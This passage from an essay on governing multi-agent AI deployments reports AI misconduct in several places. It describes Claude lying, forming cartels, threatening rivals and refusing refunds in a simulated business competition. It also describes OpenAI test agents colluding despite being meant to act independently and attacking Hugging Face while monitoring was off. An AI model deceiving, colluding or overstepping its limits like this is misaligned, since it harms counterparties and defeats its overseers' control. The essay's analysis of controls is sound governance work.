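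Another objection is that institutions already adapt. Within about five weeks of the flash crash, US regulators approved automatic trading pauses for individual shares whose prices moved too sharply. Trivedi and colleagues themselves cite repeated changes to the rules on algorithmic trading as an example of adaptation. These cases suggest that gradual reform can work when harm is visible and mostly reversible. They are less reassuring if the harm is slow, or if the people affected have already lost the power to demand reform.

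Someone must also decide how an institution should weigh people's interests when they disagree, and whoever makes that decision gains power over everyone else.

Training agents among other agents, as Trivedi and colleagues recommend, also has risks. OpenAI's agents may have deferred to each other partly because they were trained this way. Anderson also describes a simulated business competition in which Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused refunds. Anthropic attributed this behavior to training in business and in resisting hostile agents, and the behavior disappeared when Anthropic removed that training from a later model.

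Institutional reform can't replace the alignment of individual agents either. OpenAI's test was meant to keep the agents independent, but they found ways to coordinate.

### One authority or many

The Australian government's Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned a framework for deciding who can control a group of agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides deployments into three kinds by how much governance the agents share. The table pairs each kind with controls that theory and experiments support.

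| Who governs the agents | Example | Who can act | Suitable controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation | Agents that process claims inside a company | The organisation | Set every agent's goal, test the whole group, shut it down |
| Several organisations under agreed rules | A shared marketplace | The members and the operator together | Entry conditions, verified identities, fees or deposits, pauses in trading |
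| No central authority | Agents that deal with strangers on the open internet | Governments, standards bodies and providers of shared infrastructure | Common identity standards, liability laws, limits on what one's own agents may do |

Reid and colleagues stress that with each step down the table, a single organisation can apply fewer of the controls on its own. A company can replace a careless agent on its own team, but in a shared marketplace it needs the other members to agree on a rule. On the open internet, it may not even know who owns the agent it is dealing with.

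Authority over every agent helps an organisation only if it uses that authority. OpenAI governed all the agents in its test, but it had turned off the monitoring that might have caught them. When the agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, that company was in the third position. It could defend its own systems but had no say over the agents' goals, training or supervision.

Shared rules worked in the futures market in 2010 because the five-second pause applied to everyone who traded there. It did not apply to the exchanges where individual shares traded, and many of the most extreme prices occurred there. The later pauses for individual shares covered all US exchanges, so a seller could no longer avoid a pause on one exchange by moving to another.

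Where no such authority exists, an organisation can still restrict its own agents. If an agent can pay only approved suppliers and spend at most $500 a day, a dishonest counterparty can't take more than that from the agent's owner each day. But these limits do little to protect anyone else. A thousand agents that each stay within their limits can still overload a service or all sell at the same moment, and their owners have no reason to prevent this unless someone can make them pay for the damage.
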